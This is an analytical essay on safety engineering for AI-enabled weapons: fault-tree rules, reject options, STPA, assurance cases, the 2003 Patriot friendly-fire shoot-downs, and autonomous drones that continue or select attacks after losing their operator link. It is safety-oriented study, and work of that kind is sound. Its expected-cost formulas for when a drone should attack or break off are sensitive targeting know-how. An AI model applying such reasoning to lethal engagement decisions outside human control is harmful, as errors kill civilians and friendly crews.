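Safety engineers already have a cautious rule for software they know little about. It applies to fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the failure rates of components into a rate for the whole system. Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, quote a joint military handbook that sets the probability of software errors in a fault tree at 1 unless some analysis supports a lower figure. If the reject option has no such support, the other two safeguards give a failure probability of 1 in 100 at best. The rule prevents developers from claiming credit for an untested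 layer, but it does not detect a common cause of failure in two layers that have both passed their tests.

To find common causes of failure, developers have to test the safeguards together. They could feed recorded false proposals through the whole chain, with a real crew and the launcher disconnected, and count how often all the safeguards fail at once. If the joint failure rate is 1 in 90, they should expect about three joint failures in 300 trials, with only about a 4% chance of seeing none. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, they would probably see none. A few hundred trials can therefore expose a serious common cause, but confirming a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials.

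### Safeguards that work against each other

Safeguards can also interfere with each other even when each works as intended. The Department of Defense warns that measures "optimized for only one discipline may create hazards in other disciplines".

Wider margins create more work for the operator. Suppose the software handles 200 contacts an hour and refers 5% of them to the operator, who needs 90 seconds for each. The ten referrals take 15 minutes of every hour. If designers widen the margin so that the software refers 25%, the 50 referrals need 75 minutes, and the operator must either hurry or leave about ten contacts without an answer. The referred contacts are also harder than average, because they are the ones the model could not label, so an error rate measured in ordinary exercises will understate how often the operator gets them wrong.

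Monitors reduce availability, which is the share of the time that a weapon can do its job when needed. Let each of three safeguards miss 10% of wrong shots, as before, and also object to 2% of justified ones. The designers must decide how many objections are enough to block a shot. If all errors are independent, the results are:

| Objections needed to block a shot | Wrong shots that pass | Justified shots blocked |
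|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Two | 2.8% | 0.12% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.0008% |

With the same costs and shares of hostile contacts as before, requiring two objections to block a shot instead of one cuts the expected cost to about a seventh for the ship under attack, but multiplies it by about 21 for the drone over a road. Designers who count only the wrong shots would let any single safeguard block in both cases, which would leave the ship undefended against about one missile in 17.

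An analysis that looks only for broken parts will miss conflicts like these. Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which engineers examine the commands that pass between people, software and machines. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it does harm;
- it comes too early, too late or out of order;
- it lasts too long or stops too soon.

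STPA is useful for analyzing a command that blocks a shot. If the command is never given, the weapon may hit a civilian. If it is given unnecessarily, a missile gets through. If it comes too late, the interceptor can no longer turn away, and if it stays in force too long, the ship cannot defend itself. STPA thus treats missed engagements as seriously as wrong ones, which the order of precedence does not.

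The Army tried the method on its planned aircraft and the drones they launch. According to Mutuel, it revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that covered several engineering disciplines. She calls such analyses a possible approach but "not a complete solution". They show how safeguards could conflict but not how often, so developers still need to test the safeguards together.

### Assurance cases and JSP 936

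An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system, for instance that it is safe enough for a given use. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. The main claim rests on narrower ones, each with its own evidence, and the argument must include reasons why the narrower claims are enough to support the main one.

In the example of the civilian vehicle, the main claim might be that the weapon carries out fewer than 1 in 500 of the classifier's false proposals in a particular area. Three narrower claims would be that the reject option, the monitor and the operator each fail at most one time in ten there. Test results support these three, but the main claim also depends on a claim about common causes. By the formula above, 1 in 500 requires that common causes account for no more than about 1% of each safeguard's failures.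 To show that with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe some 300 failures of a safeguard, none with a common cause. At one failure in ten, this again means about 3,000 trials.

Writing the argument down makes a missing claim like this one easier to notice. Good test reports for every component can look complete without it. For a learned component, developers can build the case alongside the model, through its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. This connects each requirement on the model to a hazard of the whole weapon, so a high score on a public dataset is not enough.

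An assurance case can also become a formality, because the people who write it normally want the system approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. A reviewer who looks for reasons why the main claim could be false provides some protection, but only if they can delay the approval.

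*JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the UK MoD's policy on dependable military AI, covers software that detects, recognises and identifies objects for surveillance, learning algorithms in command systems and autonomous systems, and decision aids that develop courses of action. The policy therefore applies to an engagement function whether it advises on an engagement or controls it. It also covers large language models in personnel work, but not public search engines or predictive text on commercial messaging services. Because the scope is so broad, the amount of scrutiny has to vary greatly between systems.

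The MAA (2025), the UK's military aviation regulator, sets the level of scrutiny for uncrewed aircraft without full certification according to the assessed risk to life, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its intended use. American engineers start from the severity of a possible accident and the software's degree of control. The British approach could spare developers needless work on a harmless but highly autonomous drone. But it requires an estimate of the risk to life, which may be no better than a guess for a learned classifier in new conditions.

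### Speed and thresholds

A full assurance case takes time, and the Pentagon wants AI in service quickly. A 2025 US defence proposal aims to combine speed with rigour through a claims-based framework. It is based on the view that many test and safety processes developed for deterministic software and hardware can be insufficient for AI, and that uncertainty about testing, assurance and requirements has slowed adoption. Under the framework, a programme team states what the system must achieve and which risks it must not exceed, then collects evidence for those claims. This can save time without reducing safety. For example, engineers can skip a code review that would reveal little about a neural network and spend the time on tests in unfamiliar terrain.

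Critics argue that military AI is held to weaker thresholds than other safety-critical systems, and that the demand for speed weakens those thresholds further. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The best radar classifiers in published tests mislabel about one image in 100 under familiar conditions and far more under new ones. These rates are not directly comparable, because one counts failures per flight hour and the other counts errors per image. Other safeguards can also keep a wrong label from leading to a shot, but they would have to be extremely good, and independent, to close a gap of that size.

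Supporters of faster fielding can reply that a grounded airliner endangers nobody, whereas a ship without a working defence may lose its crew. This argument is much weaker for a planned strike, which can usually wait.

On paper, MIL-STD-882E requires the same safety work for AI as for any other software with the same hazard severity and degree of control over the system. This requirement can be weakened when a programme cannot do that work meaningfully and accepts the risk instead. The interim approvals in Hegseth's counter-drone memo could allow a similar weakening.

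A claims-based framework leaves the dispute unsettled, because a programme can write a strict or a lax figure into its main claim. If the programme manager picks the figure after seeing the test results, the system will pass. An authority outside the programme should set the figure before testing begins and publish it where secrecy allows, so that critics can challenge it.

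## Why safeguards do not transfer between air-defence tasks

An authority has to set a weapon's permitted failure rate for a particular task. Even within air defence, tasks differ so much that a safeguard that saves lives in one can cause deaths in another. To tailor safeguards as Johnson and colleagues recommended, engineers need to know which features of a task make each safeguard more or less useful.

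### What differs between tasks

Whether a reject option is useful depends largely on the time available to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so officers have some time to check the software's recommendation against other sensors. A low-flying anti-ship missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres away at 300 metres per second arrives in under a minute and a half, which leaves little time for a referral.

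Whether holding fire is a safe state depends on how much harm the target could do if it gets through. A nuclear missile could destroy a city, while a surveillance drone may only photograph a ship.

The share of friendly and civilian objects affects how many alarms are false. Near an airport, a classifier with a mediocre false-alarm rate could produce a false alarm every few minutes.

Test results and training data also go out of date faster in settings that vary more. Gravity largely determines a ballistic missile's path once its engine stops. But manufacturers can change a drone's shape, speed and route within weeks, so tests against last year's drones may be a poor guide to performance against this year's.

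A few extra minutes to decide may be of little use to a crew without a working data link, because the crew has only its own sensors and cannot ask other units about a doubtful contact.

An abort function is useful only if someone can stop the action after it has started. A commander can call back a fighter, and operators can destroy some interceptors in flight, but nobody can stop a shell after it leaves the gun.

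*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), written for CNA, has a longer list. It takes 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorts them into 13 groups. Some groups match the features above, such as the presence of protected people and objects, command and control, and the duration and area of a mission. Others, such as audit logs and legal accountability, seem to apply to every task in much the same way.

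### Three scenarios

Cruz and colleagues examined how an AI decision aid could fail in three air-defence tasks. The team was five students, including two US Missile Defense Agency employees and a Marine Corps officer. They first modelled a generic engagement in systems-engineering software and listed 30 safety concerns, ranging from a sensor failing to detect a threat to software reporting a miss as a kill.

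They sorted the causes into four types. An operational failure is a malfunction in a system or in the connection between two systems. A programming failure is an error in the AI, including one that comes from its training data. The other two types are attacks by an adversary and problems in the interaction between people and machines.

The team then drew failure trees for each scenario. Each tree starts with an accident, branches into the hazards that could lead to it, and ends with the individual failures that could cause each hazard.

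In the ballistic missile scenario, a missile that probably carries a nuclear warhead is flying towards the United States. The AI and the crew work out different responses. The crew distrusts the AI and follows its own concept of operations, the written plan for how the force should fight. The tree has four hazards: a slow response, an ineffective countermeasure, an interceptor aimed at the wrong object, and an interception at the wrong place or time. Each hazard branches into failures by the crew and by the AI.

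In the ship self-defence scenario, a destroyer's software has learned from many harmless drone swarms and overlooks a hostile one. The scenario needed two trees, one for a successful attack on the ship and one for an attack by the ship on harmless drones. The branches separate failures in the original training data from failures in what the AI later learned or recommended.

In the area defence scenario, Patriot and THAAD missile batteries and US fighters protect an airfield. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles from beyond the range of the local sensors. A strategic AI that plans for the whole region recommends attacking the bombers, and the tactical software at the airfield selects the cruise missiles instead. The team called this conflict "strategic vs. theater bias". The tree has two hazards, a threat that nobody engages and a threat that survives engagement, and each branches into strategic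 and tactical failures.

The table counts the individual failures in each scenario by type. Many failures belong to more than one type, so the columns add up to more than the total.

| | Ballistic missile defence | Ship self-defence | Area defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures listed | 13 | 9 | 7 |
| Operational | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Programming | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Human-machine interaction | 4 | 0 | 4 |
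| Adversarial attack | 0 | 2 | 0 |

If these counts are representative, better training data would help the ship a great deal but the airfield very little. The airfield's two systems can disagree even if both have identified every bomber and missile correctly and neither is uncertain, so a better classifier, a wider margin or a reject option would not settle the dispute. The airfield needs a rule for whose recommendation takes precedence and a connection fast enough to apply it.

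However, the team built much of this difference into the scenarios by choosing in advance to study trust in the first, training data in the second and conflicting recommendations in the third. A destroyer's crew can also distrust its software, and a ballistic missile system can also learn from poor data. A stronger test would examine each problem in all three tasks to see whether its importance changed.

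### The remedies

The team's main remedy for distrust was to program the AI with the same concept of operations that the crew uses, and to update the plan at least once a year. The crew would also receive training and a time limit for responding. If the crew did not respond in time, the AI would revise its recommendation using the latest data.

Having the crew and the AI follow the same plan would reduce disagreements, but it would also make agreement less informative. If the plan contains a mistake, both will make it, which is a common-cause failure. Some disagreement is useful when the AI has evidence that the crew overlooked, provided there is time to examine it. There might be enough time with an intercontinental missile, but probably not with an anti-ship missile.

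For the ship, the team recommended updating the data on enemy tactics at least monthly, keeping backups and studying how friendly forces behave. Monthly updates suit an opponent whose drones change quickly, but they require much more testing. If each update changed the model and needed about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to run about 36,000 trials a year. A ballistic missile system updated once a year would need about 3,000. The developers of the ship's software would have to accept weaker evidence, automate most of the tests in a simulator, or update less often than the threat changes.

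At the airfield, the remedies were real-time communication and software that can take account of several recommendations. Different armed services own the systems, so the services would have to agree on joint requirements before anyone wrote the software. Retraining one classifier would be quicker, but it would not resolve the conflict.

### The team's risk ratings

Cruz and colleagues rated the likelihood and impact of each failure on a five-step scale, then combined the two ratings into a risk of low, moderate or high. They used the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Risk Management Framework, which organisations use mainly to manage the security and privacy of information systems. They called the risks of their hypothetical systems "unquantifiable" and based the ratings on their own experience, so the ratings are the judgements of a student team.

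The table follows the summary tables for each scenario. Ballistic missile defence has 15 ratings for its 13 failures because two failures appear in two branches of the tree.

| Rating before mitigation | Ballistic missile defence | Ship self-defence | Area defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Team's overall rating | Moderate | High | High |

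The team described the overall ratings as averages. If low counts as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, the averages are about 2.1 for ballistic missile defence, 2.2 for the ship and 2.6 for the airfield. The ship's rating is therefore closer to moderate than to high, and it differs too little from the ballistic missile defence rating to show that either task is riskier.

The top-rated failures differ in kind. For ballistic missile defence, the team singled out the crew's failure to decide in time. For the ship, the top-rated failure was an ineffective recommendation from software that had the wrong data. For the airfield, both the strategic and the tactical system could assign the wrong forces to a threat.

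The team assigned remedies to each failure and to a stage of development, and concluded that these could reduce the risks, but it rated the failures only before mitigation. A reader can't tell whether training would lower the risk of a late decision from high to low or only to moderate. This matters for tailoring safeguards to a task, because a safeguard's value depends on how much it reduces the risk.

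The ratings are also inconsistent. The failure to give a timely recommendation in ballistic missile defence is rated low in one table and high in another. The concluding chapter first calls the conflict between strategic and tactical systems improbable, then gives it a medium-high likelihood. It also assigns all three main risks the same severity in the text, but different severities in the chart. The failure trees are still a useful list of what to look for, but an engineer should not use the ratings to decide how to divide a safety budget.

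### One classifier in different traffic

The effect of friendly and civilian traffic is easier to quantify. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It labels 99% of tracks correctly, whatever the mix of threats and other traffic. But a crew that sees an alarm needs to know how likely it is that the flagged track is a real threat, and that does depend on the mix.

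Let $b$ be the share of tracks that are hostile, $s$ the share of hostile tracks that the classifier detects, and $f$ the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{sb}{sb+f(1-b)}.$$

If half of 100,000 tracks are hostile, the classifier flags 49,500 of the 50,000 threats and 500 of the 50,000 harmless tracks, so 99% of its alarms are real. If only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 threats and 999 of the 99,900 harmless tracks, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

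A crew that fires on every alarm would be right 99 times in 100 in the first setting but only about once in 11 in the second. With the earlier firing threshold of 0.20 for a ship under attack, the expected-cost rule would permit firing on an alarm alone in the first setting but not in the second. For 99% of alarms to be real when one track in 1,000 is hostile, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 100,000.

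The mix also changes how much a second safeguard helps. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. This example assumes that 95% of harmless aircraft reply, that hostile aircraft never do, and that missing replies are unrelated to the classifier's mistakes. The crew ignores an alarm if the aircraft replies.

| Hostile tracks | Alarms that are real | Real alarms after the IFF check |
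|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 66% |
| 1 in 4,001 | 2.4% | 33% |

When half the tracks are hostile, the IFF check raises the share of alarms that are real by less than one percentage point, so a designer might reasonably leave it out to save time. When one track in 1,000 is hostile, the check removes 949 of the 999 false alarms, and 66% of the remaining alarms are real. That share would fall to about 17% if only half the harmless aircraft replied, so IFF maintenance also matters far more when hostile tracks are rare.

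A high success rate against targets is therefore poor evidence that a weapon is safe around friendly aircraft. Cruz and colleagues mention a 2020 US Army exercise in which AI helped to identify, track and destroy incoming aerial threats with a 98% success rate, and suggest that such demonstrations build confidence. They may, but that rate does not measure $f$. To measure it, the Army would have to fly many harmless aircraft past the system and count how many it flagged.

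Exercises can also teach a crew the wrong habits. If half the tracks in training are hostile, the crew will find that only one alarm in 100 is false and learn to trust the software. If there were 4,000 friendly aircraft for every threat in service, about 40 alarms in 41 would be false. A crew that still trusted the alarms would fire on friendly aircraft, while one that had learned to ignore them might miss the real threat.

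### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system operated in a mix of air traffic that did not suit its design. It did not rely on machine learning, but its crews faced the same problem of rare threats among many friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. Its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot had no general air-defence role, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

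Patriot units also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. A missile destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reported that another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Fox News, a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response. Counting the nine ballistic missiles, two of the eleven objects that Patriot engaged were friendly.

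The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. First, Mode 4, the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) mode, had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Second, Patriot, ships and radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky. Third, the board faulted Patriot's design, including its software, displays and operating rules. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust the software. The board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in 30 days the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties, while there were only nine ballistic missile engagements. The board summarised this as 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

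The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two shoot-downs amount to one mistake per million. That is a very low error rate, but the shoot-downs killed three people the system was supposed to protect.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, explains how the first mistake happened. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them. The battery's display showed the crew a missile coming directly towards them. They queried its IFF, got no reply, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

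The inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely caused by a failed power supply. The cockpit might have shown no warning. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 successfully before engine start, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft replied to any query during the mission. The missile battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped if only Mode 4 had failed, but not if the whole transponder had lost power.

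The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. As a result, the crew knew less about the surrounding airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and had paid too little attention to Iraqi weapons and false alarms.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, while the British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. The British list is more useful to a safety engineer because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other safeguards exist partly to protect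 aircraft when they do.

### Which safeguards would have helped

Narrower classification criteria would have been the closest thing to inherently safe design. The British inquiry thought that Patriot's criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. If none of Iraq's missiles could have followed the Tornado's path, the software could have excluded that path without making the battery less safe. The risk was that Iraq might have had a missile nobody knew about.

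A short delay would probably also have saved the Tornado because, according to the Ministry of Defence, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a delay helps only when the alarm is false. If the object had been an anti-radiation missile, waiting would have left the crew less time to destroy it.

The Defense Science Board's main remedy for Patriot's operating rules was to require more human control. This might have helped less in the Tornado case than it appears to, because the crew already made the decision to launch. A second officer with the same training, the same display and the same missing reply would probably have approved the shot. A data link to headquarters could have supplied different evidence, and the inquiry thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew.

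Better airspace planning could have kept the Tornado away from the Patriot batteries. It followed the published speed and height for returning aircraft, but the planners had not considered where the batteries were. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which keep some friendly aircraft out of a battery's path without changing its response to missiles. This makes them attractive when a force controls the airspace. A lone ship in contested waters lacks that control, and an enemy who learned where a corridor was could send a missile along it.

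Several of these remedies would have been harmful in the heavy missile attack for which Patriot's designers had prepared. Suppose ten missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one. If every launch needs approval, the operator can check only four in time and the other six get through, even though every alarm was real. In Iraq, where nine missiles came over 30 days, the same rule would have caused much less delay and might have saved three lives if the operator had had access to independent evidence.

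The Defense Science Board expected future conflicts to involve missile and air defence at the same time. A fixed setting would then be wrong for part of the battle. The crew would need to switch rules as the traffic changed and might forget to, as with a fallback setting. This is a reason to keep the number of settings small.

### The case for common standards

Many of the failures in 2003 occurred because forces lacked or did not apply a common standard. IFF works only if every aircraft and every battery can use it. After the inquiry, the commander of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado have a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Such measures protect an aircraft equally well from a Patriot battery, a ship or another fighter, without being adapted to each task.

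Tailored criteria also take time to develop and can go out of date. A force that narrowed Patriot's criteria to Iraqi weapons would have to change them again before sending the battery elsewhere. Otherwise, the software might fail to classify as a threat a missile that Iraq never owned. The broad criteria avoided that danger but produced more false alarms, which would be a reasonable trade-off where the threat was unknown and there were few friendly aircraft.

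CNA's *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019) distinguishes general risks, such as tampering, from mission-specific ones. It recommends that the Navy address general risks with industry and universities, and mission-specific risks through military experiments and new operating concepts. For example, protection against tampering can follow a common standard, but the number of seconds a crew gets to answer a referral has to come from experiments in its own task.

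The student project by Cruz and colleagues supports this view more than its three scenarios suggest. They listed standards and documentation as a remedy for 12 risks, including some in every scenario, and they also listed response-time limits in all three. Their most frequent remedy, "programming", covers 18 risks but is too vague to count as a shared safeguard. A response-time limit is specific enough to standardise, although the right limit might be several minutes for an intercontinental missile and a few seconds for a ship.

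Stumborg and colleagues similarly recommend one authoritative list of risk questions that each programme uses in a "tailorable way". Developers would turn the questions into contractual requirements, and commanders would use them as a checklist before an operation. This seems better than having each programme write its own list, because a team designing for missile attacks may not think to ask about friendly aircraft.

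A common standard for false alarms could require each force to estimate the mix of traffic before deployment, test the weapon's false-alarm rate, and calculate what share of alarms would be real. If the standard required 90% of alarms to be real, the classifier in the example would pass where half the tracks were hostile, but fail where one in 1,000 was, because only 9% of its alarms would be real. The traffic estimate would sometimes be wrong, but officers could correct it once they began counting the aircraft on their radar.

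## Safeguards for attack drones and target-nomination software

An air-defence crew sits beside its weapon and can usually stop the next shot. An attack drone's operator may be 20 kilometres away from it when jamming cuts the radio link seconds before impact, so the drone's designers have to plan for an engagement that ends without human control. Mistakes by target-nomination software cause harm only when people act on them, so its designers can rely on people to check the targets, but those people may have far too little time to check them all.

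### Attacks that continue after the link fails

Most small attack drones send video to a pilot, who steers them into the target. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units were hitting their targets only 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted a hit rate of about 80% for drones guided by AI.

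Such guidance came into large-scale use on Ukraine's short-range drones in 2025 and on its mid-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes how it works, based on an interview with Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. The operator finds and marks a target in the video. Software then follows the target from image to image and corrects the drone's course. If the link to the operator drops, the drone continues towards the same target. Jamming can break the link, and so can a steep dive, which can turn the drone's antenna away from the satellite that relays its signals. The link is therefore likely to fail during the final approach, when there is least time to correct a mistake.

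Russia's cheap Molniya drone has a similar function. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, it follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying the object as a tank or a car. If a bus drives in front of the truck that the operator marked, such a tracker could switch to the bus, and its output would not show the change. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025. If the tracker had switched objects in 1% of those flights, about 22 drones would have attacked something that nobody had chosen.

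In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot credits the function with a hit at 20 kilometres that he thought would otherwise have been impossible. He gives no hit rate, and Reuters says only that the target appeared to be a Russian tank. An engagement can be wrong even when the drone hits exactly the object its operator marked.

### Why the drone cannot ask a person

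A reject option needs somebody to answer. Suppose a drone over a road refers a doubtful target to its operator, and the link fails before the answer arrives with probability $j$. Without an answer, the drone breaks off. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is hostile, $M$ the cost of a missed engagement and $C$ the cost of a referral, and assume that an operator who does answer decides correctly. The expected cost of referral is then $C+jpM$, while breaking off at once costs $pM$. Referral is the better of the two only if

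$$p>\frac{C}{(1-j)M}.$$

With $M=1$ and $C=0.1$, referral over a perfect link is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 0.10. If the link fails half the time, $p$ must exceed 0.20. If it fails nine times in ten, $p$ would have to exceed 1, so the drone should never refer anything. If designers made the drone attack when it gets no answer, jamming would turn every doubtful case into an attack.

The link is also most likely to fail near real targets and the people who live beside them, because armies put jammers around the things they most want to protect.

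In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted a principle of governability, which requires AI systems to include a way to deactivate them (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, *Code, Command, and Conflict*, 2025). Nobody can deactivate a drone by radio after its link has failed, so whatever stops it has to be on board at launch. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest military argument for autonomy, but adds that the risk of unintended engagements is highest then, because no human can recall the weapon.

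### Drones that choose their own targets

With target lock, a person at least chooses the target. Some drones now choose targets themselves, though the credibility of any claim that a drone does this depends heavily on who makes it.

The best physical evidence concerns the V2U, a Russian attack drone. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Without such a system, no operator can direct the drone after launch. The examiners were Ukrainian and therefore not neutral, but a missing radio is fairly easy to verify.

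How the V2U selects targets is less certain. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left its planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones selected targets autonomously and made decisions as a group. But drones that Ukraine intercepted in the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. If no operator did, the attack was the kind of failure that limits on area and target are meant to prevent.

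Some manufacturers' claims about autonomy are poorly supported. ZALA Aero says its Lancet drone has hit fast-moving naval drones, which would suggest that it can steer itself through a difficult final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but CSIS found no evidence that it has fielded any. Examinations of its Orion drone found little of the onboard computing that AI normally requires. A commander who believed such claims might give up a pilot's supervision without a reliable automated replacement.

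TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a Swedish demonstration in January 2026. A BAE Systems Bofors drone running Scaleout software found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission, and a pilot stood by. The communications link worked throughout, so the flight did not test what the drone would do without one. With only one success, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

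### Choosing the target and limiting the search

For a drone that may lose its link to the operator, inherently safe design mostly means having a person choose the target before the link is lost. The safest arrangement is for the drone to lock onto one object that the operator has examined. Zhluktenko says that all the systems Ukraine now uses keep a significant human role, above all in choosing the target.

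If the drone has to search for itself, its designers can limit the area, the time and the type of target. Suppose it carries one warhead and attacks the first object it classifies as a target. As before, civilian vehicles appear at a rate $d$ and real targets at a rate $t$, and the drone classifies them as targets with probabilities $q$ and $r$. The chance that its one attack hits a civilian vehicle is

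$$\frac{dq}{dq+tr}.$$

With two civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, one real target per ten square kilometres per hour, $q=0.01$ and $r=0.8$, the chance that an attack is wrong is 20%. If the enemy unit has already driven away, $t$ is zero and any attack is wrong. The time limit should therefore depend on how quickly the intelligence behind the mission goes out of date, and there may be no good reason to continue the mission even if the drone has fuel for another hour.

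A more distinctive target helps too. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, searches for radar transmitters. Very few cars or buses emit signals like those of an air-defence radar, so $q$ is close to zero for ordinary traffic. The drone can still hit a radar parked next to a school, because the radar signal carries no information about who is nearby.

### A margin for lost tracks

Smoke or a building often blocks a drone's view of its target for a moment. The safety margin is the difference between the longest interruption the drone is allowed and the length of interruption after which it could easily start tracking the wrong object.

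Suppose a drone loses sight of a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second. After two seconds, the vehicle could be anywhere within 30 metres of its last position, an area of about 2,800 square metres. In a town with 50 other vehicles per square kilometre, that area would contain 0.14 of them on average. After six seconds, the radius is 90 metres and the average is 1.3, because tripling the time multiplies the area by nine. A drone that must break off after two seconds will abandon some attacks on the right vehicle, but with a six-second limit, the operator's original choice of target would be a poor guide to which vehicle the drone hits in traffic.

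On an open plain with no other vehicles, six seconds might be perfectly safe. The limit should therefore change with the mission.

### When breaking off is dangerous

An attack drone can usually break off more safely than a ship can hold fire, because its crew is not under threat and another drone can often try again later. The exception is a target about to do harm, such as a rocket launcher preparing to fire.

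Mishra and colleagues describe warning systems that look for civilians or for symbols on humanitarian sites and pause the engagement when they detect a risk. The pause gives the operator time to decide if the link to the weapon is working, but without a link the weapon can only break off the attack or resume it on the same doubtful evidence.

A drone that breaks off an attack still carries a warhead. The Gaze, citing Reuters, reports that jamming has caused thousands of drones to crash prematurely. Each armed one may leave explosives where it comes down, even if self-deactivation works. If a drone turns for home instead, its own side's air defences may not recognise it.

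Let $H$ be the expected harm from the discarded drone and $W$ the cost of a wrong engagement. Continuing costs $(1-p)W$ and breaking off costs $pM+H$, so the drone should break off when

$$p<\frac{W-H}{W+M}.$$

With $W=20$ and $M=1$, the drone should break off over empty fields, where $H$ is close to zero, if $p$ is below 0.95. Over a town where $H$ is 2, it should break off only if $p$ is below 0.86. A drone with $p=0.90$ would then break off over the fields but attack in the town, which seems backwards.

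This result arises partly because $W$ was held constant when it should have increased. A town with enough people to make a falling drone dangerous also has more people near the target. With $W=40$, the threshold is 0.93 and the drone breaks off again. There is still a problem, because the case for breaking off is weaker when the drone has nowhere safe to go. Planners can reduce $H$ before launch by choosing a route that passes places where the drone can come down away from people.

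### Procedures before launch

Most procedural safeguards for these drones have to be applied before take-off. An officer approves the target or the search area, someone checks how old the intelligence is, and the operator sets the limits on time and lost tracks. After take-off, little remains to be done except keeping the video for investigators.

Testing is difficult because few places permit realistic jamming. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms lack access to ranges with the conditions their products might face in the field. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wants to expand that access. A firm that tests its drone only with a good link does not learn how the drone behaves when the link is jammed, and the drone's safety depends on that behaviour.

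Modular equipment makes testing even harder. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone AI software for target recognition and final approach that developers can add to various drones. A tracker that passed tests on a slow drone with a steady camera may lose its target more often on a fast one that shakes.

A drone's low price limits the safeguards designers can add. CSIS puts the original cost of a Molniya drone at about $300, and a second sensor or a well-tested self-destruct device could cost more than the rest of the drone. The cheapest drones, which armies launch in the largest numbers, will therefore probably have the fewest safeguards.

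### Errors in a long list of targets

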